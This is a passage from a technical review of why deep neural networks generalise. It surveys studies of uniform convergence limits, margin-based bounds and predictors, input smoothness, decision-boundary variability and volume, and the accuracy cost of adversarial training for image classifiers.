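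They also constructed cases in which every uniform convergence bound fails. In one, the inputs to a linear classifier contain a clear signal and many noisy values. Gradient descent learns the signal, so the classifier is almost always right on new data, but it also fits the noise in its training examples. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a set that is as typical a sample as the original, but the classifier gets all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on this sample too, so its limit on the difference between sample error and true error cannot be much less than 100%. This remains true even if the bound covers only accurate classifiers that gradient descent finds.

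Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers specific artificial examples in which models are trained without explicit regularisation. They note that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, and the result does not affect bounds derived in other ways.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a broader limit on any measure computed only from the training set and the trained network. Suppose the network's architecture can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and the training set has at most d/2 examples. Then any such measure's estimate of the true error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and data source.

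A simplified case shows where the 1/8 comes from. There are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and a network correctly classifies the 500 in its training set. If the labels of the other 500 match its predictions, its true error is 0. If they are random and there are two classes, its true error is about 0.25. The measure has the same value in both cases because the network and the training set are the same, so it must differ from one of the two errors by at least 0.125.

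A measure that also takes the training algorithm into account can do better. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same network, its training error is an accurate estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich class of functions well, no measure can accurately estimate its error for every source of data. One such class is the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones at chosen positions in a bit string is odd.

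These theorems allow any source of data, including data very unlike real photographs, and they concern the size of the error, whereas the experiments above only rank networks. A measure could therefore still rank ordinary image classifiers well. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their first theorem covers. They recommend looking for bounds that apply to particular combinations of algorithm and data.

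### Recent tests

Some newer studies limit their claims in this way. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) fixes the data set, architecture and training algorithm, varies the other settings, and tests whether sharpness and a complexity measure together account for the generalisation gap, defined as test loss minus training loss. It counts how often networks violate the expected order, uses linear regression to see how much of the variation in the gap the two measures explain, and then repeats the analysis on mixed collections of networks. Unlike a gap in accuracy, a gap in loss also grows when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes, so a measure could predict it partly by detecting overconfidence.

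*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) limits its claim to networks whose tangent kernel stays nearly constant during training. *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) is more sceptical of such measures.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) reports the highest correlation in this recent work, a τ of 0.84 between the gap and a measure based on the curvature of the loss. The study used small networks with at most three layers and varied the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 images. More data generally shrinks the gap, so the correlation may partly reflect the size of the training set. Jiang and colleagues kept the training set fixed, so the 0.48 they found for their best measure is not directly comparable.

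## Do margins predict the generalisation gap?

Statistical theory gives a reason to expect a small generalisation gap when margins are large. Some kinds of margin predict the gap well within particular collections of networks, but the ordinary input margin mostly does not. Deliberately enlarging margins doesn't reliably improve a network.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an upper limit on a network's error that depends on its logit margins. Take a network with L layers, weight matrices A₁, …, A_L and n training examples, and choose any threshold γ above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

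error on new data ≤ S(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ) / n) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other terms are:

- **S(γ)** is the share of training examples whose logit margin is γ or less. It counts both mistakes and narrow successes.
- **‖X‖** is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all training inputs. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√n, so the term containing it shrinks like 1/√n as the training set grows.
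- **W** is the width of the widest layer. Because only its logarithm appears, a network can have a vast number of weights without making the bound much worse.
- **R** is the spectral complexity, which for a ReLU network is

R = ∏ᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖ · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i. The term bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors in that layer, after subtracting a reference matrix fixed before seeing the data. For most networks the reference can be zero.

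Raising the threshold γ increases the first term of the bound but decreases the middle term. Suppose the middle term is 0.5/γ, 5% of the training examples have a margin of 2 or less, and 30% have a margin of 5 or less. The first two terms then sum to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 with γ = 2, and to 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 with γ = 5. The theorem holds for all thresholds at once, so we can use the lower figure.

The proof requires counting how many networks one needs so that every network of a given complexity has nearly the same outputs as one of them. When margins are large, small differences in output don't change any prediction, so a coarser approximation is enough and fewer networks are needed. The proof uses a loss that is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for an example with a margin above γ, and in between for an example classified correctly with a smaller margin. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse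 Neural Networks* (2025) uses a margin loss in the same way. Since this loss is never smaller than the error, the error on new data is at most the loss on training data plus any bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data.

The bound would be false if it contained γ without R, because scaling up the weights alone could push it towards zero. With R included, multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes both the margins and that layer's spectral norm ten times larger, so R/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the same reason why normalisation is critical.

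Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw logit margins of the two networks had similar distributions, but after division by R‖X‖/n, the margins of the network with true labels were clearly larger. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins cancelled the growth. Weight decay barely changed the normalised margins, which matched its small effect on test error.

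The ranking of data sets was less convincing. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn something from CIFAR-100 and nothing from random labels. A bound based on spectral norms also did badly in the comparison of about 40 measures described earlier. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), which extends the theory to quantum neural networks, describes margin-based measures as among the strongest predictors of generalisation, but this is true only of some of them, in some collections of networks.

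### Predicting the gap from margins at several layers

A bound has to hold for every network, so it may be far too high for most of them. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* drops the guarantee and fits a formula to networks whose gap is already known. It also measures margins inside the network. Any hidden layer splits a network into a part that computes features and a part that classifies them, and the second part has a decision boundary in the space of those features. The method has five steps:

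1. Choose the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. At each of these layers, estimate how far every correctly classified training image is from the boundary. The estimate is the one-step approximation described earlier, but with the gradient taken with respect to that layer's values.
3. Divide each distance by the square root of the layer's total variance, which is the sum of the variances of its individual values over the training set. Without this step, one could change the distances by scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down.
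4. Summarise each layer's distances by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark the ends of the distribution without its outliers.
5. Take the logarithms of these 20 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the gap.

The researchers trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets with 32 layers on CIFAR-10, and 324 such ResNets on CIFAR-100. They varied width, weight decay, normalisation, image alterations and other settings. They judged the regression by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average gap, and negative for worse ones. Adjusted for the number of regression inputs, R² was 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 for the three sets of networks, in the order above. The table gives R² for networks left out of the fit.

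| Inputs to the regression | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without dividing by the variance | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Input layer only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
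| Output margins, normalised as in Bartlett and colleagues' bound | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

Margins at several layers predicted the generalisation gap better than margins at the output. Of the three hidden layers, the last was the best predictor for both CIFAR-10 collections and the first was the best for CIFAR-100.

The researchers also argue against using only the smallest margin, because one odd image can determine it, but they did not test it alone. In their closest test, they used one statistic per layer, which predicted the gap much less well than all five. Small margins do carry information about the gap, however. When the researchers related each statistic to the gap separately, the lower fence had the strongest link at every layer of the convolutional networks. For the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the upper fence had the strongest link at three of the four layers.

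The design may make margins look more predictive than they are. To get networks with small gaps, the researchers gave some of them such strong weight decay that training accuracy fell. Part of the variation in the gap then comes from how well a network fits its training data, which can be measured without margins. The comparison of 40 measures avoided this problem by training every network to the same loss.

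### A harder test for the same method

In the dissertation *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton repeated the regression on the eight tasks of the 2020 competition. Nearly all of those networks fit their training data. When the regression used only hidden layers, R² on left-out networks was between 0.93 and 0.96 on three tasks and 0.69 on photographs of flowers. It was below 0.25 on the other four tasks and negative on two of those.

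Some of the regressions failed because they used too many statistics for too few networks. On the smallest task, one version used 20 statistics with only 21 networks, and its average R² was about −2,200. When Mouton kept just the third quartile and the upper fence of each hidden layer, R² became positive on every task, but it was only 0.38 for photographs of pets and 0.30 for pictures of clothing. Mouton attributes these low values to the small differences in test accuracy among the networks in those two tasks. Input margins alone did worse, with an R² below 0.2 on five of the eight tasks.

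Which layers matter also seems to depend on the problem. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) studies networks that detect photographs containing parts of other photographs. Across 20 kinds of image, the gap correlated clearly with margins at the first and last layers, but not with those at the layers in between. The gap here is not quite the usual generalisation gap, because these networks have to handle images processed in unfamiliar ways.

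### The area under the margin distribution

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10, varying only the size of the random starting weights. For each network they divided the logit margins of all 10,000 training images by the product of the layers' norms, sorted them and plotted them as a curve. The area under this curve reflects the margins of all the images, not just the smallest one.

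Networks with a larger area had a lower test error, while those with many images close to the smallest margin had a higher error. The researchers sorted the networks into groups of ten and plotted each group's averages, which shows the trend but hides how often the measure would misrank two individual networks. The result also gives little evidence about networks that differ in depth, width or training method.

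Late in training, the images with the smallest margins seem to matter most. Once a well-performing network had classified all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images correctly, Banburski and colleagues could gradually discard all but the 200 with the smallest margins without harming its test accuracy. But the important images differed between training runs, so one could not pick them out in advance.

### Margins in the directions in which images vary

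Plain input margins track accuracy when only the network's width changes, but not when many settings change at once. In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (2024), Mouton, Theunissen and Davel attribute this failure to the direction in which the margin is measured. The nearest boundary point often differs from the original image in ways that real images never differ from each other. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network may change its answer when those pixels light up, but they are black in every test image too.

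They therefore measured distance only along directions in which the training images vary a lot. Principal component analysis finds these directions: the first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. An automatic rule selected between three and eight components for each data set. The researchers then ran a version of DeepFool that could move an image only along those components, and averaged the distances over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. The first step of the calculation is

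constrained margin ≈ m / ‖P∇m‖

where m is the logit margin, ∇m its gradient with respect to the input, and P the matrix that keeps only the gradient's parts along the chosen components.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the data vary widely in the first but hardly at all in the second. Networks A and B both have a logit margin of 2 at some input. A's margin changes at a rate of 0.5 with the first number and 4 with the second, while B's changes at rates of 2 and 1 respectively.

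| Network | Plain input margin | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / √(0.5² + 4²) = 0.50 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |
| B | 2 / √(2² + 1²) = 0.89 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

New inputs will differ from this one mainly in the first number, and A tolerates a change there four times as large as B does, although B looks safer by the plain margin.

Mouton and colleagues ranked the competition's networks by their average margin and compared the ranking with test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's τ.

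| Images | Plain input margin | Constrained margin | Margin at first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| House numbers | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Pets | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Clothing | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
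| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. On the competition's score, constrained margins averaged 27.3 on the four final tasks, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry and 24.2 for the method of Schiff and colleagues. The design choices for constrained margins were made using the other four tasks. The comparison left out a strong rival method that tests a network on images from a separate image generator.

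The one-step approximation predicted accuracy better than the more precise DeepFool distance, so poor distance estimates do not explain why plain input margins did badly. The direction in which margins were measured mattered much more. When the researchers measured margins along ten components at a time, starting with those of highest variance, τ fell gradually as the variance decreased and eventually became negative.

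Constrained margins also have weaknesses. On the first CIFAR-10 task, margin was clearly related to accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differed between the two groups, so the measure is unreliable for comparing networks of different depths. On the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, it did worse than the plain margin, and the researchers found no single setting that explained this. The method also uses variance as a proxy for relevance. One could construct data in which the classes differ along a direction of low variance, and the method would then search for the boundary in the wrong directions.

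*Neural Expansion* (2026) also uses a margin measured in a chosen direction, the "generalization interval". If the network is approximately linear near an input, the interval is at least about the logit margin divided by the rate at which the logits change in that direction. Since logit margins grow during training, the paper gives this bound as one reason the intervals should grow too. But, as with the input margin, the interval can still shrink if the logits' rate of change grows faster than the logit margin.

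### Mislabelled and corrupted images

An average margin can also mislead because of which images it includes. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, trained networks of increasing size after corrupting 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. For some networks they gave these images wrong labels, and for others they replaced the images with random noise but kept the labels. They searched for the nearest boundary point with a slower but more accurate method than DeepFool.

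Average margins grew with network size for every kind of image. In the same network, mislabelled images and noise images both had smaller margins than clean ones, but on MNIST only the wrong labels clearly raised the error on held-out images. A small margin was therefore not a reliable sign of poor generalisation. The contrast was weaker on CIFAR-10, where noise images also reduced accuracy somewhat.

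Wrong labels reduce margins because the boundary has to pass between any two images that the network has fitted to different labels. If a 3 is labelled 8, many ordinary 3s are now close to an "8", so their margins shrink too. This explanation cannot apply to noise images, which are far from all other images. The researchers speculate that moving the boundary further from such isolated points brings little benefit in training.

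They conclude that average margins are a fair way to compare two networks only if both have learned similar proportions of such images. This may be one reason a measure works within one data set but fails across several.

### Changing the margin on purpose

The studies so far show correlations. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) set the margin directly in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*. They scaled all inputs to the same length, fixed the size of each layer's weights throughout training, and used a squared loss that pulls every training example towards a chosen logit margin.

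With this control they produced a counterexample to the pattern that Bartlett and colleagues had found. They trained one network on 1,000 MNIST images with true labels and another on random labels, and chose a target margin 100 times as large for the second. The network trained on random labels had larger spectrally normalised margins but a test accuracy of 10%, against 81% for the other. The theorem still holds here, but its upper bound on test error is uninformative. The bound for the network trained on random labels must be at least about 90%, since that is its error. The bound for the other network is even higher because its normalised margins are smaller, although its actual error is 19%.

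In another experiment, two networks learned the same 500 correctly labelled images with nearly identical normalised margins, but one also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images. That network reached 35% test accuracy, while the other reached 81%. Normalised margins on a set of correctly labelled images therefore do not determine how well a network generalises.

In ordinary training, however, Farhang and colleagues found that test accuracy rose with the normalised margin. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and varied the starting weights, the target margin or the normalised margin itself. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve in all three cases. This supports the view that the link Banburski and colleagues found is causal, since they too varied the starting weights.

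Farhang and colleagues explain both findings by modelling very wide networks as random functions that fit the data. In this model, a network's output on a new image is a signal learned from the training set plus random variation, and the normalised margin sets the ratio between the two. Averaging many networks with small margins should then help as much as training one network with a large margin, and it did in their experiments on telling odd digits from even ones.

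For full-sized networks, the most direct test is to add the margin to the training loss. The loss in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* penalises an example by max(0, γ − d), where d is its approximate distance to the boundary and γ the desired distance. It applies this penalty at the input, at hidden layers or at the output, and adds a little cross-entropy to help training. As noted earlier, it moved the boundary further from CIFAR-10 images than cross-entropy did. With the full training set, this brought no gain in accuracy:

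| Setting | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all training images | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all training images | about 90% | about 90% |
| ImageNet | about 78% | about 78% |
| MNIST, 80% of labels wrong | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarial images | 33% | 44% |

The gains appeared under harder conditions. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the better versions of the loss led by 4 to 10 points. When trained on only 68 MNIST images, the best version led by about 3.7 points. Enforcing margins at all the chosen layers worked better than enforcing them only at the input, which agrees with the evidence that hidden margins predict the gap better.

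Later methods have not settled whether enlarging margins improves generalisation. Mouton and colleagues report that two large-margin methods, from 2018 and 2023, did not improve it. CalMO, the 2026 method that penalises a steep logit margin, raised test accuracy much more with some optimisers than with others. Mouton and colleagues suggest that enlarging only the constrained margin might work better, but they did not train networks that way.

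## Does a smoother function or a simpler boundary go with lower test error?

Networks whose outputs change slowly around the data usually have lower test error than steeper networks trained on the same task. The evidence that a simpler boundary goes with lower test error is weaker. Adversarial training is a clear exception, because it flattens the boundary and moves it away from the data but often raises the network's error on ordinary images.

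### Slope at the data

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image data sets to test whether the input Jacobian norm is related to generalisation. One group consisted of 2,160 networks that all fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Networks with a lower norm, averaged over test images, tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

They also compared pairs of networks that shared every setting but one. Training on random labels, using the whole training set for every step, and training without randomly altered images each went with worse generalisation and a higher norm. Both networks in a pair had the same depth and width, so these cannot explain the differences.

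However, the norm measures the slope of the class probabilities, which level off at high confidence, as in the worked example at the start. If two networks have equally steep logits, the one that is unsure about more test images has the higher norm. Networks are often less sure about images they get wrong, so part of the correlation may arise because the norm is higher on likely mistakes. It is tiny on confident mistakes, so it does not help detect them.

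Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) introduced geometric complexity in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. It is the sum of the squared derivatives of all logits with respect to all input numbers, averaged over the training examples. For a linear classifier this equals the sum of the squared weights, so penalising it is the same as weight decay. In deep networks, Dherin and colleagues found that weight decay, penalties on spectral norms, larger learning rates and smaller batches all lowered geometric complexity. These choices often improve test accuracy too, but each also changes other properties of the network, so lower geometric complexity need not be the reason.

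Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, reports that geometric complexity increases during training. This fits the steady rise in the slope of the logits that Gamba and colleagues observed over epochs. Rosca also found that gradient descent drifts from the continuous downhill path because it moves in finite steps, and that this drift can work against steepness by acting as a smoothness regulariser.

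Classifiers can differ in smoothness and still have the same test accuracy. Rosca and colleagues found this on MNIST, where classifiers trained with different step sizes differed in smoothness throughout training.

### Smooth fits need many weights

Test error and the input Jacobian norm both peak near the interpolation threshold. Rosca and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a network at the threshold has enough capacity to fit its training data but not enough to do so smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Take n training examples of d numbers each, with partly random labels, and a network with p weights that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant K satisfies

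K ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting the labels at all takes roughly n weights, but fitting them with K near 1 takes roughly nd. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The formula gives these lower limits:

| Weights | Lower limit on K |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.65 million (the small Inception network described earlier) | 9.7 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The proof starts with a single function that has Lipschitz constant K. When the input dimension d is large, such a function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, provided the inputs are well spread out. The chance that it differs from its average by a fixed amount at a random input is about exp(−d/K²). To fit noise, it must differ in the right direction at most of the n examples, which has a chance of about exp(−nd/K²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of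 them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/K². Rearranging this gives the formula.

The theorem limits how smooth a fit can be, but training may not find the smoothest fit that a large network allows. Real images also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the relevant d and the number of weights needed are probably much smaller. K is the steepest slope anywhere, whereas Gamba and colleagues measured average slopes at particular images. Their finding that networks become less steep as they grow beyond the threshold agrees with the formula but does not confirm it.

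### Networks that train identically and predict differently

Measurements on the training data cannot determine how a network behaves on other inputs. Litman and Guo (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* by constructing two networks that go through exactly the same training but differ at a test input.

Let F(w, z) be the output of any network with weights w at input z, and let z* be an input outside the training set. The second network is

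G(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z) · φ(w)

Here ψ is a smooth bump that is zero at every training input but not at z*, and φ is a function of the weights whose value changes during training. The extra term is zero at the training inputs for any weights, so both networks have the same outputs, losses and weight gradients there, and gradient descent gives them the same weights at every step. At z*, the extra term changes by ψ(z*) times the change in φ, so the two networks' predictions change by different amounts.

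No measure that uses only the weights and the network's behaviour at the training inputs can distinguish these networks, including the loss curve, the logit margins and the sharpness. The two networks also have the same input Jacobian norm at the training inputs, because the bump is flat there.

Limiting the slope can rule out the extra term, but requiring differentiability does not help, because both networks can be infinitely differentiable. If the extra term is 0 at the nearest training input, 0.5 away from z*, and 2 at z*, its slope must reach at least 4 somewhere in between, so a limit below 4 rules it out.

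Litman and Guo also bound the part of a network's movement at test inputs that its movement at the training inputs does not determine. The bound is proportional to h^(m − d/2), where h is the largest distance from any possible input to the nearest training input, d is now the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and m is the number of derivatives the network has. The bound applies only if m is greater than d/2, and it grows with the size of those derivatives.

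These conditions are hard to meet. If images lay on a 30-dimensional surface, the network would need at least 16 derivatives, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Halving h on such a surface would take about 2³⁰ (a billion) times as many images. The bound shows how smoothness could let training determine test predictions, but it is unlikely to explain the accuracy of real image classifiers.

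The construction also changes the network's design by adding a bump at one chosen input. No standard architecture contains such a bump, so knowing the architecture could also rule it out. We have to assume something about the function between the training examples, and the most natural assumption is a limit on how fast it changes.

### Boundaries that move between training runs

In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network's decision boundary moves when they retrained the same kind of network with different random choices. They define variability as the probability that two such networks assign different classes to a new input. For new inputs they used 100,000 synthetic images made by generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

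Variability closely followed test error. Both fell as training progressed and as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images. With 20% wrong labels, both went through double descent over epochs. Lei and colleagues also compared 25 plain convolutional networks and 25 ResNets of different depths and widths, training each five times. Networks with lower variability were more accurate, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. This was stronger than the correlation for the marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between models without test data.

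Part of this link is a mathematical necessity. Suppose a share q of training runs classify some input correctly. Two runs agree whenever both are right, so they agree on this input with probability at least q². The average of q² over all inputs is at least the square of the average of q, which is the accuracy. It follows that

average error ≥ 1 − √(1 − variability)

If two runs disagree on 19% of new inputs, their average error must be at least 9.5%, because at least one run is wrong on each of those inputs. Low variability does not imply low error, though, since networks that make the same mistakes in every run have zero variability.

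Lei and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. Suppose a fraction η of the training set is enough to train a network that disagrees with the original on only a share ε of new inputs. With m training examples, and assuming that the examples left out are easier than average, the error is at most of order

1/√m + ε + η log(1/η)

The full formula contains the term 8η log(e/η), which exceeds 100% once η is above about 3%, so the limit is useful only if a tiny part of the training set almost reproduces the boundary.

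Variability measures how stable a boundary is, and a stable boundary can have any shape. Lei and colleagues object to judging boundaries by their curvature because they think a strongly curved boundary results from a hard task and does not cause poor generalisation.

### The size of the boundary

A convoluted boundary has a larger surface than a simple one in the same region. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the size of this surface. They call it volume because the boundary of a network with n input numbers has n − 1 dimensions.

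The size of a decision boundary can be estimated with a formula for tubes that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. Thickening a surface by a small distance r on both sides gives a layer whose volume is about 2r times the size of the surface. One can therefore compare the sizes of two boundaries by picking random points in a region and counting how many lie within r of each. The precision depends on the number of points and not on the dimension, so 100,000 points were enough even for images.

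For each point, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method to look for a change of prediction within distance r, measured as the largest change to any pixel. They prove that for a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, using this measure instead of ordinary distance changes the result by a nearly constant factor. The count may be too low because the search can miss the boundary. It was less reliable far from the data in networks trained for a long time, whose gradients there were nearly zero.

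Burfitt and colleagues concentrated on two regions. One consists of small cubes around the training images. The other consists of small cubes around boundary points between classes, which they found by repeatedly halving the line between two training images of different classes. They varied dropout in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks with different starting weights for each setting. The convolutional networks gave these results:

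| Data and optimiser | Dropout with the best test accuracy | Dropout with the smallest volume near training images | Volume between classes as dropout rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | Highest rates | Highest rates | Rises |
| MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | 0.3 | Rises |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly |

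The decision boundary's volume near the training images was smallest at or just before the point of best accuracy. Between the classes, the boundary generally grew as dropout rose, even while accuracy was improving, so a more accurate network did not have a smaller boundary everywhere.

Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again smallest close to the best accuracy, but the volume between classes fell with dropout under SGD and rose under Adam. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was best where the volume between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks, each at a low point in the volume between classes. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is a weak test, because at least one of two noisy curves measured at a handful of settings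 is likely to have a turning point near the best accuracy by chance.

The results for convolutional networks are more consistent, but varying dropout cannot show that a smaller boundary causes better accuracy, because dropout may affect both separately. The networks with more dropout also trained for longer, for example 30 epochs without dropout on CIFAR-10 and 80 epochs at a rate of 0.5. The boundary changes with training time, so part of the effect may come from the extra epochs. Boundary volume has not yet passed a ranking test like those described earlier, which varied several choices in turn.

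### Distance and curvature in many directions

Paiton and colleagues examined the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of both a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70. For each image they searched for the smallest change that alters the prediction, then for the smallest such change at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also located the boundary along 100 random mixtures of these directions.

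The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy when the researchers moved images by a given distance in the direction they found first or tenth.

| Distance moved | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
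| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

After ordinary training, the boundary was almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the researchers added directions, and the boundary was usually close in mixtures of directions too. Adversarial examples therefore fill large connected regions around an image instead of isolated pockets. This is compatible with Sutton and colleagues' finding that random changes rarely flip a prediction, because 50 directions are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

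Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in versions of the networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because curvature depends on second derivatives. The decision boundary curved more near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images. In the ordinarily trained network, the boundary tended to curve away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places.

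Adversarial training did not make the surroundings of an image simpler in every way. The researchers counted which classes lay across the boundary along the 50 directions, and the mix became more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and six of ten in the WideResNet-70.

Distance to the boundary and curvature varied much more with training method than with architecture or test accuracy. The two networks with ordinary training had similar distances to the boundary although they differed in accuracy. The study used only four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained once. It is good evidence that the training method matters, but weaker evidence about accuracy because it allows only one comparison between networks with ordinary training. On MNIST, the researchers repeated the training five times and found little variation between runs.

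### The adversarial training counterexample

A flatter and more distant boundary does not always mean better generalisation. Adversarial training produces such a boundary, but it lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images by more than four points. Lei and colleagues also found much lower test accuracy after adversarial training, in three architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which such a loss is unavoidable. Each input has one strong number, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak numbers, which vary randomly but are slightly correlated with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier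 that uses it is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who may change every number by 0.06 can move the weak numbers' average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier that relies on this average is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong number is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

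Both classifiers in the example have flat boundaries, so curvature does not cause the loss of accuracy. The loss also depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the largest change to any single number, the strong-number classifier's boundary is much farther away than the weak-number classifier's. In Euclidean distance, the weak-number classifier's boundary is farther, at 3 from a typical input compared with 1, because small changes to 10,000 numbers add up.

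Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that with continued adversarial training, networks kept getting better at resisting attacks on training images but became worse at resisting attacks on test images. Stopping early worked about as well as most of the proposed improvements to adversarial training. A large distance between the boundary and the training images therefore does not guarantee the same distance for test images.

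More data reduces the loss in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training, which suggests that a shortage of data causes some of the loss. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added 50 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10. Their largest network reached 93.25% on ordinary test images and 70.69% under attack. The first figure is still below the 95.25% that the ResNet-50 reached with ordinary training.

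Lei and colleagues found that the decision boundary varied more between runs after adversarial training, and they concluded that it had become more complex. But Paiton and colleagues found that it became flatter. Both can be right, since a boundary can be nearly flat in every run and still end up in a different place each time.

The counterexample of adversarial training shows that a simpler boundary, meaning one that is flatter and farther from the images, is not enough for low test error. A simpler boundary could still go with lower test error among networks trained in the same way. Adversarial training sets a harder task, because the network must classify the whole neighbourhood of each image correctly and may need to ignore features that help on ordinary images.

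### The cost of forcing smoothness

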